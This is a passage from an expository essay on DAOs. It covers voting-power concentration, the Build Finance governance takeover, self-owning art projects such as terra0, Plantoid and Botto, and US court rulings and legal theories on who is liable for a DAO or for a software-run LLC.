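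Some DAOs also have a security council, a small group of key-holders who can halt or change the code in an emergency without a vote. A council could have helped The DAO in June 2016, when fixes for its code were waiting for members' approval. But it also allows a handful of people to overrule everyone else, for good or bad reasons.

Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examine three further rules that many DAOs have added:

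- **Registration:** holders must register their wallets before their tokens count as votes. This lets a DAO keep out tokens that should not vote, such as those in its own treasury.
- **Staking:** holders must lock up their tokens for a period, which favours people who care about the long term.
- **Delegation:** holders can assign their votes to somebody else while keeping the tokens.

Each rule has a sensible purpose, but Pahari and colleagues argue that each also concentrates power. They read the contract code of the 48 public, active DAOs on Ethereum with the largest treasuries as of May 2024, and measured who held tokens and who had registered them on 1 September 2025. In 32 of the 36 DAOs that require registration, holders had registered fewer than half of the tokens entitled to vote. In 15 DAOs, registering means staking, so holders who want to vote must give up the freedom to sell their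 tokens.

The table uses their measurements for five DAOs. The last column is calculated as half of the registered tokens, the most anyone would need to win a vote if every registered token took part.

| DAO | What it runs | Tokens in holders' hands | Registered tokens | Enough to win any vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nexus | Mutual cover against losses | 98.5% | 72.3% | 36.1% |
| Uniswap | Exchange | 62.9% | 19.2% | 9.6% |
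| Compound | Lending | 94.8% | 19.2% | 9.6% |
| ENS | Names for blockchain addresses | 36.8% | 4.1% | 2.0% |
| Maker | Stablecoin | 100% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

All percentages are shares of the tokens issued. A minimum turnout rule can raise the number of votes a proposal needs, and people who see a hostile proposal can register in time to oppose it. On that day, someone who bought and registered another 1.6% of Maker's tokens could still have outvoted everyone already registered.

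### Who votes

Turnout depends heavily on whether one counts holders or voting power. If ten of a DAO's 1,000 holders own 80% of the tokens and only those ten vote, turnout is 1% of holders but 80% of voting power. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025), which covers DAOs on a blockchain called the Internet Computer, measures turnout by voting power. Meneguzzo and colleagues instead count addresses, treating any that has ever voted or made a proposal as active. Even by this generous definition, participation across 50 DAOs was low, meaning under 10%. They also found that a few people made most of the proposals.

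The votes that people do cast come from very few hands:

- In the lending DAO Compound, three voters were on average enough to make up a majority of the votes cast, according to earlier research that Pahari and colleagues cite. A second study they cite found the same for three wallets in most of the DAOs it covered.
- Fewer than ten participants controlled 17 of 21 governance systems in another study, which Meneguzzo and colleagues cite.
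- At Uniswap, the largest single voter cast 46% of the votes on average between September 2020 and April 2022. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) derives this figure from records of the five biggest voters in each vote. Concentration fell gradually over the period, though it stayed high.

These samples lean towards large and active organisations. Pahari and colleagues left out DAOs that had held no vote in the previous six months and those run by a closed group, so voting power in the average DAO may well be more concentrated than in the ones they studied. Counting wallets can also understate or overstate concentration, because one person can own several wallets, while a single delegate's wallet may carry the votes of hundreds of holders who chose that delegate.

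Delegation is the usual remedy for low turnout. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) finds that it often concentrates voting power further, because token holders hand their votes to a few delegates, who often share few of their views. The study compares delegates' votes with what their supporters seem to want, using a method modelled on the Wahl-O-Mat, a German website that matches voters with parties.

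Lack of time may explain some of the apathy. A DAO asks its members to judge code changes, loan terms and budgets, sometimes many in one month. *Monitoring Limits in DAO Governance* (2026) proposes testing this with the number of proposals per active voter each quarter as a measure of workload. If overload is the cause, control should become more concentrated once that number passes some threshold, and a DAO could spread control more widely by putting fewer proposals to a vote. If holders stay away because their stakes are too small to matter, fewer votes would not help.

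### Build Finance

Low turnout is dangerous when votes can move money. Build Finance DAO, which started around September 2020, planned to fund new ventures that would use its token, BUILD. In February 2022 one person gathered enough BUILD to carry a vote. The first proposal to give that person the power to create new tokens failed, but the second passed. The new controller sold the DAO's holdings, issued more than a billion BUILD tokens, and made about 160 ether, or $470,000. The money then went through services that hide where coins come from. Members asked for the money back but did not receive any.

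Unlike the theft from The DAO, this attack needed no mistake in the code. The rules gave control to whoever had the most votes, and somebody bought them. The takeover pays when

$$\text{cost of the winning votes} < \text{value that control lets the buyer take}$$

Suppose all of a DAO's tokens are worth $1 million, its treasury holds $500,000 in other currencies, and 8% of the tokens usually vote. An attacker who quietly buys a little over 8% spends about $80,000 and takes the $500,000. The tokens then become worthless, but the attacker is still about $420,000 ahead. If half of the tokens voted, the same attack would cost over $500,000 and lose money.

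A minimum turnout rule and a long delay between the vote and the payment both make the attack harder. Staking helps too, because the attacker must lock up tokens whose value the attack will destroy. A right to leave with one's share, like The DAO's split function, would protect members who notice in time, though the 2016 attacker abused that same function.

The power to create tokens lets a majority make itself permanent. Pahari and colleagues found that 30 of the 48 DAOs they studied set no overall limit on new tokens. Eleven of those 30 cap the yearly increase, typically at 1–2%, and the other 19 let members vote to create any amount.

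Nobody forked Ethereum for Build Finance. The sum was small, and as far as the ledger was concerned the members had agreed.

### The claim that DAOs have no managers

Pahari and colleagues write that a traditional organisation recruits managers and trusts them to decide, while a DAO puts decisions to a vote of all token holders. This is formally accurate for most DAOs, which have no board or chief executive with the legal power to direct them. But somebody still has to do the work of managers, which includes deciding which proposals are ready for a vote, writing the code, holding the keys to a multisignature treasury and reacting when something breaks.

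Those people also have interests of their own, which is the principal–agent problem that The DAO's design was meant to abolish. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an analysis of 872 DAOs in which project owners, administrators and developers had, on average, enough votes to decide alone in 7.54% of them, or about 66. That figure excludes DAOs where insiders needed any support from others. The paper also cites research on trading around DAO votes, which found that people who managed proposals earned 9.5% more than the market by trading on what they knew, while other voters earned no significant short-term return.

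One reply from defenders of DAOs is that public companies look much the same, with a few large shareholders deciding most votes and small ones rarely voting. This is a fair comparison of voting, but a company director who traded on an unannounced decision would risk prosecution, and shareholders would have someone to sue. Members of a DAO often cannot tell who made a decision, and courts have had to work out who is legally responsible for a DAO.

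Another reply is that a delegate is a weaker kind of manager than a director, because holders can take back a delegated vote at any time and anyone can look up how a delegate voted. This is an advantage over a board that meets in private, but only if holders pay attention, and most have not.

Defenders also point out that unhappy members can leave. They can sell their tokens, and because the code is usually open, a group can copy it and start again. Selling works well when an organisation declines slowly, but it did little for the members of Build Finance, whose tokens lost their value along with the treasury.

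Perhaps the best reply is to give up the strong claim. Hassan and De Filippi's definition in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization* requires independence from central control, which allows human managers as long as no one of them is in charge. A DAO that executes votes automatically and has a few dozen active delegates can plausibly meet that standard, but one whose founders hold both the keys and the votes cannot. Allen and colleagues write in their survey that many crypto projects are "decentralized in name only".

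### Paying for themselves

The DAO had no income, because the theft came before it had funded any project. It also had almost no running costs, since whoever called the contract paid the transaction fee. Later DAOs pay programmers, auditors and delegates, and may earn fees from the services they run.

Few studies compare the two. Meneguzzo and colleagues score a DAO's finances by the size of its treasury, with the top mark for more than $1 billion. That shows how long a DAO can run at a loss, which is a different thing from breaking even. A DAO with $12 million that spends $3 million a year and earns $1 million has six years left, however impressive the treasury looks today. (These figures are invented too.)

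In 28 of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, the treasury held at least 10% of all the DAO's own tokens, and in two, ResearchHub and Sturdy, it held about 80%. These tokens are a poor reserve because selling them to pay the DAO's bills pushes down their price and gives the buyers votes.

Many DAOs become inactive without formally closing. Meneguzzo and colleagues began with 5,999 DAOs from public directories, mainly a Kaggle dataset. Only two from that dataset met their requirements for voting on the blockchain and recent activity, so they built their own sample of 50. Some of the rejected DAOs probably vote on Snapshot instead, and others may have been tests that nobody meant to keep. Other DAOs had a single purpose and stopped once they achieved it or failed. ConstitutionDAO, which formed in November 2021 to buy an original copy of the US Constitution, is defunct, as is FreeRossDAO,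 which campaigned for the release of Ross Ulbricht, the founder of the online drug market Silk Road.

About 75,000 of the ether recovered from The DAO in 2016 was never returned to its owners, and by early 2026 it was worth more than $220 million. DL News reported that in January 2026 Green and the others in charge of distributing the money announced that they would use it to make Ethereum more secure. According to Gitcoin's *TheDAO Security Fund* (2026), the fund is depositing 69,420 ether from the old extraBalance account with the Ethereum network, which pays depositors for helping to run the ledger. The fund expects to earn about $8 million a year, a return of roughly 4%, and plans to spend only that income on security researchers and tools.

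On those terms, the fund can cover its own spending for as long as Ethereum pays depositors, something the original DAO never did. Community members choose the projects through several kinds of vote, including one in which many small donations attract more matching money than a few large ones.

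## 2016–2026: artworks and a forest designed to own themselves

Token holders at least loosely own a DAO, because they vote on how it spends its money and can sell their stakes. During the same years, a few artists tried to eliminate human ownership of a forest, a family of metal plants and a program that makes pictures.

### terra0: a forest that buys itself

Paul Seidler and Paul Kolling had the idea for terra0 as students at the Berlin University of the Arts, and Max Hampshire joined them soon afterwards. Seidler, Kolling and Hampshire (2016), in *terra0*, cite both StorJ and Hearn's self-owning car as models. A forest has one advantage over either, because its stock grows back without anybody working on it. Their plan has five steps:

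1. The founders buy a plot of woodland and write a smart contract to act for it.
2. They sign the land over to the contract and receive terra0 tokens, which represent the price the forest still owes them.
3. Every six months a program on an ordinary server fetches satellite pictures of the plot and estimates the number, age and condition of the trees. An oracle copies the results to the blockchain.
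4. The contract works out how much wood it can sell without shrinking the forest, and sells licences to log that amount. Buyers fell the trees and take them away themselves.
5. The contract spends its income on buying back the terra0 tokens. Once it holds them all, no person has a claim on it, and it can save up for more land.

In the more detailed version of the plan, the founders first raise money by selling the tokens to the public, so the forest owes those buyers its price.

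The satellite program is a weak point because it runs outside the blockchain, so whoever controls the server can change the tree count and with it the number of trees for sale. The founders would also have to adjust the program by hand whenever the forest bought more land. Seidler and colleagues accept that this simplest version meets only three of their seven criteria for an autonomous agent.

### How long the forest takes to pay

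In the white paper's calculation, a hectare of medium-old spruce costs about €10,000 and yields up to 10 cubic metres of wood a year. At €30 per cubic metre, that brings in €300 a year, so the forest pays off its price in about 33 years. Seidler and colleagues leave out the rising value of the trees as they age, as well as running costs and interest. Interest makes a large difference to the result.

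Suppose a plot costs €30,000 and earns €1,500 a year after costs. (Both figures are invented.) Each year the debt D grows by the interest rate r and falls by the income A:

$$D_{t+1} = (1+r)D_t - A$$

Starting from the price P, the debt reaches zero after n years, where

$$n = \frac{-\ln(1 - rP/A)}{\ln(1+r)}$$

| Interest rate | Interest in the first year | Debt repaid in the first year | Years to buy the land | Total paid |
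|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | €0 | €1,500 | 20 | €30,000 |
| 3% | €900 | €600 | 31 | about €46,500 |
| 4% | €1,200 | €300 | 41 | about €61,500 |
| 5% | €1,500 | €0 | never | no limit |

At 5%, the forest's whole income goes to interest and the debt stays at €30,000 forever. Above 5%, the debt grows. The forest can buy itself only if its yearly income, A, is more than the yearly interest on its price, rP.

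The forest in the white paper earns 3% of its price each year, so it could never repay a lender who charged 3% interest or more. The plan therefore depends on founders willing to lend at little or no interest. The trees gain value as they age, but the contract can turn that gain into money only by felling more trees or selling land.

### What terra0 built

In 2016 the terra0 group planned a crowdfunding campaign. Hampshire said in Institute of Network Cultures' *Terra0* (2016) that they also wanted an institution behind them in case of legal trouble. According to Weird Economies' *The development of terra0*, their first larger prototype was a tenth of a hectare of woodland 30 kilometres east of Berlin, with about 100 conifers. The owner let the group use the land for free, and terra0 did not hold title to it.

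The group counted the trees by hand and with drones, then chose satellite images because they needed the least upkeep. But even with one count a year, the images cost more than the wood would sell for. By the white paper's figures, a plot of that size yields about €30 of wood a year. The group also could not find buyers for such small amounts.

Kolling told the artist Simon Denny in Outland's *Simon Denny & terra0* that a full test would have meant buying a forest and hiring programmers and lawyers. The group broke the idea into smaller experiments instead.

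Flowertokens (2018) tested whether a ledger could track changes in a living thing. The group terra0 planted 100 dahlias in a Berlin co-working space and issued a non-fungible token (NFT), a unique digital token, for each plant. A camera monitored the flowers, software updated the tokens as they grew, and people traded the tokens online. The experiment left open how buyers could check a flower's state without trusting terra0's camera. In 2021, collectors of early NFTs rediscovered the tokens and traded them at high prices.

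Premna Daemon (2018) was a bonsai tree with sensors and its own wallet. Visitors to the exhibition donated ether and received nothing in return. When the tree needed water, light or pruning, its contract sent a payment to the museum, and the staff did the job. The payments were so small that they worked more as a signal than as a wage. Four institutions hosted the tree in turn.

For Art Dubai in 2022, the group tried a different incentive. Visitors could buy a "certificate of care" for each 15 minutes of the fair, but only while sensors showed that a potted plant was healthy. Fingerprints DAO, the collectors' group that ran the booth, took a share of the money, so it had a reason to look after the plant.

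In May 2022 terra0 had a black gum tree planted on a college campus in Pittsburgh for the Carnegie International, a major exhibition. The group also set up the Pittsburgh Lobby for Tree Personhood to persuade the city or the state to declare the tree a legal person. If it succeeds, the organisation is to become a company with the tree as its only owner. Carnegie Museum of Art already calls the tree the organisation's "de facto owner". The Allegheny Front's *Carnegie International project seeks legal personhood for a tree* reported that, some months after the planting, the college still owned the few square feet of ground. The museum was paying a local charity to water and weed around the tree, and had agreed to support the project for 99 years.

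### The forest terra0 ended up with

The group now has a real forest, though not the kind described in the white paper. According to LAS Art Foundation's *Autonomous Forest* (2025), the Berlin foundation commissioned the work, which consists of two plots of mainly birch and alder at Reesdorf, near Beelitz. A German non-profit association founded by terra0 holds legal title, because a land registry must record a legal person as owner.

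Since 15 December 2025 anyone has been able to buy an NFT for 0.08 to 0.1 ether, roughly $170 to $210 at March 2026 exchange rates. Each NFT corresponds to a patch of about 118 square metres, but the buyer does not own any land. Holders who lock up their NFTs can vote in a DAO called the Community Council.

*The New Autonomous Forest Experiment on Ethereum* (Peaster, 2025) reports that the association is legally bound to carry out the Council's decisions as long as they fit the project's mission and German non-profit law. Its board therefore has some room to refuse. The board answers to the association's ordinary members, a smaller group who must identify themselves, pay €50 a year and take part in meetings. Fitting a blockchain organisation into German law took several years, and *Building a DAO Within German Law* (Seidler, 2026) lists foundations among the alternatives the group considered.

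The founders have also given up the original source of income, selling logging licences, which Kolling described to Outland as "an exploitative creation of value similar to conventional forestry". The money now comes from NFT sales and membership fees. The association earns money from each NFT only when it is first sold, so it will need new buyers or gifts to keep paying for the forest.

### Plantoid: a sculpture that collects donations

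Primavera De Filippi, the legal scholar who co-wrote the definition of a DAO quoted earlier, is also an artist. In 2015 she began making Plantoids, metal sculptures of plants that have cryptocurrency wallets. As visitors send money, the sculpture's leaves open one by one. When the wallet reaches a set amount, the money pays for another Plantoid. Her art collective, Okhaos, suggested $1,000 for an early one.

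Smart contracts on Ethereum run the commission and fix certain features of the next sculpture, such as its form, size or materials. According to Bitcoin Magazine, members of the Plantoid's DAO can submit designs, and comment or bid on each other's. A vote decides which design wins, and the contract pays the artist. Myers's 2015 review, *Plantoid*, points out that a single piece of software combines the work of art, the artist and the art dealer.

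De Filippi has described such entities as "completely independent and self-sufficient", and Futurism's *"Digital Plants" Are the First Blockchain-Based Artificial Life Form* calls the Plantoid "essentially self-sufficient". These descriptions are fair as far as running costs go, because a sculpture in a gallery needs little besides electricity. If nobody donates, it sits idle, whereas Hearn's taxi would go bankrupt without income.

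According to STWST's *Plantoid*, people must design the sculpture's successor, gather the materials, and weld or assemble the parts. If $200 of the $1,000 goes on metal and the artist charges $20 an hour, the rest pays for 40 hours of work. If each visitor gives $5, the sculpture needs 200 donors to raise the $1,000.

It is hard to tell how many Plantoids have paid for their successors. Museum of Crypto Art's *Primavera De Filippi creates the First Spore of her Plantoid* records that De Filippi made the first successor herself, at a workshop in Linz. The numbering had reached 16 by 2023, but Gazelli Art House's *Plantoid16* credits that sculpture to her as well. Other artists may therefore have built far fewer than 16 with donated money.

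Gifts have also partly given way to sales. Plantoid 16 produces animated poetry for people who send it cryptocurrency. In March 2024 the auction house Sotheby's offered an NFT "seedling" from Plantoid 15, which De Filippi had made with generative AI, with an estimate of $7,000 to $10,000.

### Botto: pictures chosen by vote

Botto has earned far more than the other two. The German artist Mario Klingemann designed it with the software collective ElevenYellow and launched it in October 2021. He told Fortune (2025) that Botto makes images and tries to sell them, and that the money "keeps it alive". The process repeats every week:

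1. An algorithm writes text prompts, and image models such as Stable Diffusion turn them into pictures, up to 70,000 a day.
2. The software picks 350 pictures to show to an online community, BottoDAO.
3. Members vote for their favourites. People who hold more of the BOTTO token have more votes.
4. The winning picture goes to auction as an NFT on the marketplace SuperRare.
5. The votes feed back into the algorithm and influence the pictures it makes next.

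Anyone with at least 100 tokens, worth less than $6 in March 2026, can receive a share of the proceeds. The community has more than 28,000 members, about 5,000 of them active, according to *This artist has made millions of dollars. And it's not even human* (Chung and Holland, 2026). The number who vote on the art may be smaller still, since Botto's *Year in Review 2024* reported 1,719 voters that year.

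Botto's first picture sold for about $325,000 and the next for about $430,000. Fortune (2023) reports that NFT trading then fell by more than 90% between January and October 2022, but Botto kept selling. Its total sales reached $3 million by April 2023 and passed $6 million by March 2026. The 2024 auctions brought in 279 ether from 48 works. Sales and royalties in 2025 came to 645 ether, or $1.84 million, according to accounts published by Botto's team. One older work, *Err Hold*, accounted for 100 ether of that.

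Botto normally keeps 85% of the auction price. Under one BottoDAO proposal, once a reserve of tokens runs out, 45% of revenue is to go to voters, 45% to the treasury and 10% to a "Botto Autonomy Wallet". On a $10,000 sale, Botto would receive $8,500, of which voters would get $3,825, the treasury $3,825 and the wallet $850. If the treasury's share alone pays the running costs, covering each dollar of cost takes about $2.60 in sales. Members could change this by voting themselves a smaller share, and a later proposal lists high reward payouts among the treasury's problems.

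It is unclear whether art sales alone have covered Botto's costs. In spring 2024 the DAO also raised $1.67 million by selling tokens to investors. At the average exchange rate in the 2025 accounts, that is about twice what the 2024 auctions earned. Most of Botto's bills are in dollars, while most of its income is in cryptocurrency and is uneven. According to Botto's website, in one month sales fell 92% from the month before and the treasury lost 31% of its value.

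People do much of the work. A group of "stewards" manages the finances and arranges exhibitions, and BottoDAO pays its core contributors from the treasury. The creators say that people's only part in making the art is correcting typing errors in the auction texts, but that leaves out the voters, whose taste trains the algorithm. In 2025 members voted to let the software choose its own descriptions and themes. The theme for the period under way in March 2026, "Collapse Aesthetics", was the first it picked without a vote.

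That month Botto had a booth at the art fair Art Basel Hong Kong, where cameras captured visitors' expressions and the software used them in 20 videos, priced from $12,000 each. In June members unanimously approved *BIP-102* (MannyBotto, 2026), which proposed selling a picture from the treasury through a group exhibition, with only half the proceeds going to Botto.

### Thought experiments or businesses?

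| Project | Source of income | Who controls it | Legal owner | Did income cover costs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| terra0's test wood | Sale of wood | terra0 | The lender of the land | No |
| Autonomous Forest | NFT sales and fees | The association's board, guided by votes | The association | Too early to tell |
| Plantoid | Gifts, later also art sales | De Filippi, donors and hired artists | Probably whoever buys the sculpture | Running costs are close to zero |
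| Botto | Art sales and a token sale | Stewards and token holders | Unclear | Uncertain, though it has kept going since 2021 |

The artists' comments give some support to the view that these were thought experiments. Kolling likes white papers because they let an artist start with "big, complicated ideas with literally no budget". De Filippi called the Plantoid an attempt to illustrate an idea through art. On that view, it did not matter that terra0 failed to sell any wood, because its purpose was to make people ask whether a forest could own itself.

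This describes the white paper well but not Botto, which has found buyers for more than four years, most of them after the NFT market collapsed. Premna Daemon and the Plantoids are somewhere in between, since people did send them money, enough to keep a small object going as long as a gallery housed it.

The incomes probably differ because self-ownership adds to the price of Botto's art but not to the price of timber. A cubic metre of spruce sells for about €30 whether a contract or a forester sells it, and the satellite pictures add a cost. Collectors who buy from Botto pay partly for the story of a machine that earns its own living, and that story may be worth much less the second time. Simon Hudson, who helps to lead Botto, said he did not know how repeatable its success was and called it "almost singular". Truth Terminal, a chatbot that also began as an art project, made its money from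 a token instead of from selling its work.

Botto's years of sales are good evidence that software can make things people will pay for, but weaker evidence that it can keep the money, because the stewards still run the treasury. Human signers control even the Autonomy Wallet at first, and BottoDAO plans to hand it to an AI agent only when the technology is ready.

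## 2014–2026: legal forms for an organisation with no human owner

Botto has voters, stewards and a treasury, but no clear legal owner. American courts can treat a group like this as a general partnership by default. Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form one, whether or not they mean to. Each partner is liable for all of the partnership's debts, so a creditor can collect the full amount from any partner who has the money.

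Suppose three friends sell prints online without registering a company, and a court awards a customer $30,000 against the business. If two of the friends are broke, the third has to pay the full amount and can then try to recover the others' shares. If they had registered a limited liability company (LLC), the customer could normally collect only from the company, and the friends would lose no more than they had put into it.

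Many DAOs never registered as legal entities. When some lost people's money or broke the law, federal courts in California had to decide who was liable.

### Token holders as partners

The bZx Protocol was a set of smart contracts for lending cryptocurrency and trading with borrowed money. Its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, ran it through LLCs until August 2021, when they handed control and $80 million in assets to a DAO whose token holders would vote on what to do. Kistner said publicly that when regulators asked them to comply, there would be nothing they could do, "because we've given it all to the community".

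On 5 November 2021 a hacker emailed a bZx programmer a Word document containing malicious software, which exposed the programmer's private keys. The hacker took about $55 million. The bZx DAO voted for a compensation plan that the victims said would take thousands of years to repay them in full. Nineteen users who had lost $1.7 million between them sued for negligence.

In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (March 2023), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California ruled that the users who sued had plausibly alleged a general partnership among everyone who held the DAO's tokens. Holders could vote on hiring, on goals and on paying themselves from the treasury, so they shared in both management and profits. The defendants objected that unlimited liability for every token holder would radically expand partnership law. The court answered that the people behind bZx could have registered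 the DAO as an LLC but chose not to. Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack* describes the ruling as apparently the first to consider in substance what a DAO is under state law.

In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, had already sued the DAO's successor, Ooki DAO, for running an unregistered trading platform that did not check its customers' identities. Nobody defended it in court. Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the crypto firm Grayscale, gave the likely reason in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*, which is that anyone who appeared for the DAO would have identified themselves as a member and perhaps become liable for what it did.

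In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California entered a default judgment on 8 June and imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations. Judge William Orrick treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, which counts as a "person" under the commodities law. He also banned further violations and ordered the DAO's website closed, because that might be the only way to give the ban any effect. The order also covered companies hosting the site or registering its name, according to *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley* (McGinley, 2023), issued the next day, but web hosts have no power over smart contracts on a blockchain.

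Orrick did not say which people would have to pay if the DAO did not. The third case, against Lido, came closer to that question. Lido pools its customers' ether, deposits it with the Ethereum network and keeps 5% of the rewards, about $50 million a year according to the complaint. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of Lido's tokens on an exchange in spring 2023 and sold them at a loss in June. He then sued, arguing that Lido should have registered the tokens as securities.

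Lido did not respond to the lawsuit, *Samuels v. Lido DAO*. A company called Dolphin CL appeared instead and argued that nobody could sue Lido because it was only a set of programs that anyone could copy and run. The federal judge, Chhabria (2024), rejected this argument in November 2024. According to the complaint, Lido made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 people, which software running by itself does not do.

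Samuels also sued four investment firms as partners in Lido. The table shows what the complaints in the two partnership cases alleged about each defendant and whether the judge let the claim go ahead.

| DAO | Defendant | Alleged role | Claim went ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| bZx | Kyle Kistner | Co-founder who took part in decisions | Yes |
| bZx | Tom Bean | Co-founder who took part in decisions | No, though the court found it plausible that he held tokens |
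| bZx | Hashed and AGE Crypto | Investors who took part in decisions | Yes |
| bZx | The founders' two LLCs | Had run the software, but no sign that they held tokens | No |
| Lido | Paradigm | Bought 10% of the tokens and guided development | Yes |
| Lido | Andreessen Horowitz | Bought $70 million of tokens and promised to take part in governance | Yes |
| Lido | Dragonfly | Bought $25 million of tokens, then voted to sell itself more | Yes, as a closer call |
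| Lido | Robot Ventures | Joined in a purchase of tokens | No |

These rulings came at an early stage, when a judge assumes the complaint is true and decides only whether it describes a valid claim. Neither court found that any of these defendants owed money.

The two courts also differed on who counted as a partner. In the bZx case, anyone who held a token was a partner. Samuels argued for a narrower group of holders with enough tokens to have a real say in the business. Chhabria accepted that theory as plausible, but left open whether the evidence would later show a smaller partnership of the founders alone or a larger one of every holder, which would have briefly included Samuels himself.

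The narrower version also fits better with the SEC's view that The DAO's tokens were securities partly because scattered holders could not control the people running it. It is hard to see how holders with too little power to count as managers could be liable for what the managers did. If only the large holders are partners, the small ones can be ordinary investors, and both rules can apply to the same DAO.

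The Lido investors later tried to move the dispute to arbitration. According to Duane Morris' *Key Crypto Class Action Trends* (2025), the court ruled in September 2025 that the defendants had given up any right to arbitrate by first litigating for many months. A federal appeals court reached the same result in October in *Houghton v. Polychain Alchemy*, another suit against the alleged partners in a DAO. Both cases stay in court, but neither ruling settles who the partners are.

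### A company with no members

Partnership law looks for people behind an organisation even when its founders claim there are none. Shawn Bayern's proposal, which began with an article in 2014, goes in the opposite direction. It uses the LLC, a form designed to give its founders as much freedom as possible. As Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets it out, the method has four steps. Carol, the developer of the drawing agent, could carry them out as follows:

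1. She registers an LLC and becomes its only member, which is the term for an LLC's owners.
2. She has the company adopt an operating agreement, the private contract that contains its rules. The agreement commits the company to whatever the agent decides.
3. She transfers the server, the code and the copyrights to the company.
4. She withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

The agent would still have no legal personality, but the company would. The company could own the drawings, sign a contract for a server, and sue a customer who did not pay. The agent would decide when the company did these things, and no owner could overrule the agent.

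The software can be simple. Bayern's examples include a program that brokers cloud computing and one that holds money until both sides of a deal have delivered. But it needs some way to answer a lawsuit, because an organisation that fails to appear in court can lose by default, as Ooki DAO did. Bayern suggests that, at the start, the founder could hire a lawyer whose only power is to defend the company.

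The first three steps are fairly ordinary. Single-member companies are common, an LLC can own machines and copyrights, and in Bayern's view courts already enforce agreements much vaguer than the one in step 2. The last step is difficult because many American states dissolve an LLC that has lost all its members.

State rules on companies without members vary. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model for several states' laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. New York's statute dissolves a company with no members but lists circumstances in which it can continue. Virginia lets people form a company before it has any members and sets no default time limit for finding a new one after the last member leaves.

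Bayern argues that the 90-day rule is only a default, which the operating agreement can change. The model act lists the dissolution rules that founders cannot change, such as a court's power to close a company, and the 90-day rule is not among them. On this reading, Carol's agreement could replace 90 days with 90 years.

A dissolved company also continues to exist while it winds up, collecting what it is owed, selling property and paying its debts. Winding up can last for years, and non-members can be in charge of it. Bayern thinks software could control a company at this stage too.

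### Scherer's objections

The lawyer Matthew Scherer doubts that any court would accept step 4. His main legal argument is that a company with no members would stop being an LLC, because New York's statute defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons". The model act likewise assumes that either members or managers run every company.

Bayern answers that a statute's definitions do not override its operative provisions. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and a later section of the law provides for companies that temporarily have no members. Under the model act, "member-managed" means "not manager-managed", so every company is one or the other, even if nobody is managing it.

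Scherer also pointed out that New York's statute refers to a manager as "him or her", which suggested that managers must be human. This is the weakest objection, since companies have managed other companies in New York for decades.

Bayern's argument is stronger on these points, because a rule about how long a company can go without members makes no sense if a company without members cannot exist. But the drafters of the model act allowed memberless companies so that people could set up "shelf" companies and add members later. Bayern accepts that a shelf company differs from one that software runs indefinitely. A court could therefore allow shelf companies and still decide that no legislature intended to let software run a company indefinitely.

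Scherer argues more broadly that a court would find the result absurd and refuse to allow it. Bayern asks in reply how the case would reach a judge. In his example, a robot's company buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when it is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that no human owns the company. It is unclear what wrong the neighbours have suffered, or what a court should do about it. Returning the house to the seller or seizing it would be unfair to somebody. Bayern adds that lawyers once found single-owner companies strange too.

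This is persuasive for the house, where everybody got what they paid for, but less so if the robot has injured somebody and the company has no money. The victim would then have good reason to challenge the arrangement, and a judge would have good reason to look for the person who set it up. Bayern's argument is based on the text of statutes rather than a decided case about a software-run company, so it seems a court could decide either way.

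### Owners in name only

Bayern also offers ways to reach nearly the same result without relying on step 4. In one, Carol forms two companies, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both. Each company still has a member, so neither breaks a rule against having none, but no person owns either company, directly or indirectly. Corporate law stops shares held in this circular way from voting, but LLC statutes generally have no such rule.

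Another method keeps human members but makes them powerless. Bayern imagines a company with 1,000 members, chosen almost at random and paid a small sum to join, whose rules allow a change only if 990 of them agree. Eleven refusals would block any proposal. To be safe, the founder could pay 20 members to promise in advance to vote no.

Simpler versions might be enough in practice, such as four friends agreeing that nobody may interfere with the program unless all four consent. Bayern contrasts this with a company in which Carol stays on as the only member. That company would protect the software's independence much less reliably, because by default she could rewrite the agreement at any time and take the money.

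The law of the state that registers a company governs its internal rules, and other American states generally respect those rules. So if one state accepted any of these structures, founders everywhere could register there.

### Algorithmic entities

The law professor Lynn LoPucki called companies of this kind "algorithmic entities". In a 2018 article with that title, which Bayern quotes, LoPucki wrote that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting the premises of Bayern's argument.

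Several features of the scheme would make such companies hard to regulate:

- Operating agreements are private, so a regulator might never learn that a program was in charge.
- A founder who expected a lawsuit could rewrite the agreement, or simply lie about who the members were.
- Two companies that owned each other could register in different states, which would slow down any investigation.
- Fraud requires human intent, and it is unclear how a court would apply that rule to a company that only software controls. Bayern mentions this problem but sets it aside.

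The bigger worry is deterrence. A regulator can fine or close a company, but the threat of prison or disgrace also restrains the people who run ordinary companies. That threat has no effect on a program unless somebody has designed the program to respond to it.

Bayern replies that the state could still regulate, sue or dissolve an algorithmic entity like any other company. Ordinary LLCs have hidden the owners of expensive New York property for years, and nobody proposes to abolish LLCs because of it. The comparison holds for secrecy, but a human owner hidden behind a company still has to worry about being found.

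A registered company with no members would in some ways be easier to sue than Ooki DAO was. An LLC's public filing normally gives its name, address and registered agent, who accepts legal papers for it, whereas the CFTC had to ask the court's permission to notify Ooki DAO by other means. Algorithmic entities that never register would be the hardest to deal with, and no change to LLC law would affect them.

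### Statutes written for DAOs

Some legislatures have created legal forms for DAOs. A DAO that adopts one avoids the partnership problem, because California's default rule does not apply to an association formed under another suitable statute, including another state's.

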